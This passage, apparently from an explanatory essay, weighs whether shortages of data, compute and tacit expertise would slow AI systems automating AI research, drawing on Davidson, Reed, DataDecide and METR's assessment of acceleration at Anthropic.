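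Davidson's examples show that learning methods can transfer widely. But they are well-known successes, and methods that worked in only one area attract less attention, so the examples can't show how often a new method would transfer.

### Skills that researchers never write down

Reed argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that missing data would also delay the automation of AI research. Researchers learn from experience how to design experiments, coordinate many projects and run very large computing clusters, and they write down only part of what they know. Chip manufacturing depends on similar knowledge. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described each task aloud, the recordings would take months, the first attempt to use them would fail, and such delays would add up to several years.

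Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, says experts in attacking AI systems are already in short supply. His company needs them to build environments in which models learn to resist hidden malicious instructions. He also warns that environments built too quickly are of poor quality. McIntyre sells this work, so he knows the problem well but also stands to gain if it is hard.

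Davidson partly agrees with the sceptics. He thinks data limits could significantly delay the point at which AI matches human AI researchers. If models continue to generalise poorly from reinforcement learning, developers may have to build data for most of the many tasks in AI research. He is more confident in his claims about what happens after AI matches human researchers.

Spending more may shorten the delay by letting AI companies hire more experts, though training new ones takes time. According to Transformer, the companies' spending on outside data grew within two years to billions of dollars a year, compared with the tens of billions they spend on compute.

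### Automated experiments still need compute

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that many past improvements in pretraining data look easy to automate. A researcher changes a filter, trains a model on the filtered data and compares its score with the previous model's. An AI system could propose and run such tests around the clock, without the research judgement that Reed considers hard to learn. If so, the large share of past progress that came from data would be a reason to expect faster progress after automation.

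The compute needed to test datasets limits data curation. In DataDecide, tests on small models identified the better of two datasets in about 80% of cases, using about 2% of the target run's compute. Fifty such tests would use about as much compute as the full run. If a full run takes 10²⁶ operations, each test takes about 2 × 10²⁴, which is about 200,000 times as many as the largest run in the experiment on data and model design.

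Suppose a developer sets aside the compute of one full run for tests, and automation raises the number of ideas from 50 to 5,000. Each test can then use only 0.02% of a full run. If the true quality of the ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 50 is typically about 2.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 5,000 about 3.7. But the developer chooses by test results, so the expected quality of the choice is this number multiplied by the correlation between test results and true quality:

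| Number of ideas | Compute per test | Assumed correlation with true quality | Expected quality of the choice, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% of a full run | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.5 | 1.8 |

With these invented correlations, a hundred times as many ideas can bring a moderate improvement or none. The break-even correlation is about 0.55. Improving how well small runs predict large ones would therefore help more than generating still more ideas, and AI systems could work on that too.

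Data quantity is less of a problem for research than compute. Davidson notes that a developer can run more experiments without more data, because every experiment can use the same data.

Compute also limits how much new data developers can produce. Transformer cites guesses that developers already spend about 20% of their compute on generating data. If examples beyond the human level took four times as much compute to write and check, data generation would use 80% of the original budget, leaving little for experiments and training. A shortage of human data would then become a shortage of compute, and compute by definition grows slowly in a software intelligence explosion.

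### How much does fixed compute lower the returns?

If many improvements work better in larger training runs, researchers with a fixed amount of compute may make slower progress than in the past. In September, Davidson wrote that progress might be half as fast without growth in training compute. This would halve *r* and could prevent an explosion, though he regards it as a limit on compute, not data.

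Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the correction is probably smaller. The size of the error depends on how a company measures its progress. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the apparent gain is a factor of 3.3. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company would train a model with the 2026 methods using only 10²⁵ operations. If matching that model with the 2025 methods takes 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5.

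The logarithm of 2.5 is about three-quarters of the logarithm of 3.3, so *r* would fall by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.5 would become about 1.1, still just above the threshold. The correction is modest because the company compares methods only a year apart, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compare methods over more than a decade, during which compute grew enormously. Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the figures needed to calculate the true correction.

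Data may be a partial exception to this limit. Ho suggests that a developer might get large gains at constant compute by building better environments for reinforcement learning, but adds that improvements in data could also depend on scale. He thinks that limits on compute make an explosion less likely but don't rule it out.

### How much do weak curation tools matter?

Some weaknesses of current methods for data attribution and selection would slow self-improvement more than others. Estimates of how individual training examples influence a model are often inaccurate, but the gains from better data in 2019–2025 mostly came from improved text extraction, rules and classifiers, which don't need those estimates. Poor attribution may matter more once training data has to be better than what humans can produce, because people would no longer be able to recognise the best examples by reading them,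 and developers would have to rely on estimates of each example's effect.

Small experiments that rank datasets wrongly are a more immediate problem, because the differences between candidate datasets may shrink as datasets improve. An automated search might then run more tests that each yield less information.

The agents' narrow searches in Curation-Bench are probably the easiest weakness to fix, because adding one rule already broadened them, and newer models may search more widely without being told to. But each attempt in Curation-Bench took only a short fine-tuning run. An agent that has enough compute for only five large experiments has much less room for failed ideas.

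Checker errors and model collapse differ from the other limits because they can build up over generations of models. Keeping the original human data reduces the risk of collapse, but no such data exists for new techniques.

### Progress at Anthropic

The best evidence of actual acceleration comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal results and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimate Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that they are confident faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

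The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks have clear answers, and Reed would expect fast progress on such tasks, so the result doesn't contradict his claim about work that is hard to check.

METR's researchers also looked for limits and saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. They say they aren't confident in this conclusion, and that their view of the possible limits changed several times during the assessment. Outsiders can't examine the reasons because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*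 (2026).

The acceleration is an estimate from past results, while the absence of limits is a forecast. The other forecasts in the debate cover different periods, which makes them look more opposed than they are:

| Forecast | Forecaster | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|
| No serious limit from data, algorithms or compute | METR | The 12 months after the assessment |
| Data limits could cause a significant delay | Davidson, for Forethought | Until AI matches human AI researchers |
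| Data limits make it take less than twice as long | Davidson, for Forethought | The software intelligence explosion itself |
| AI learns most work in competitive industries within a year | Davidson, for Forethought | After the explosion |
| Missing data adds several years | Reed, in Transformer | The whole process, including the automation of AI research |

Davidson and Reed could both be right about a long delay before AI matches human researchers. They disagree about what happens after that. Davidson expects progress to accelerate despite the data limits, while Reed expects it to depend on slow deployment in the rest of the economy.
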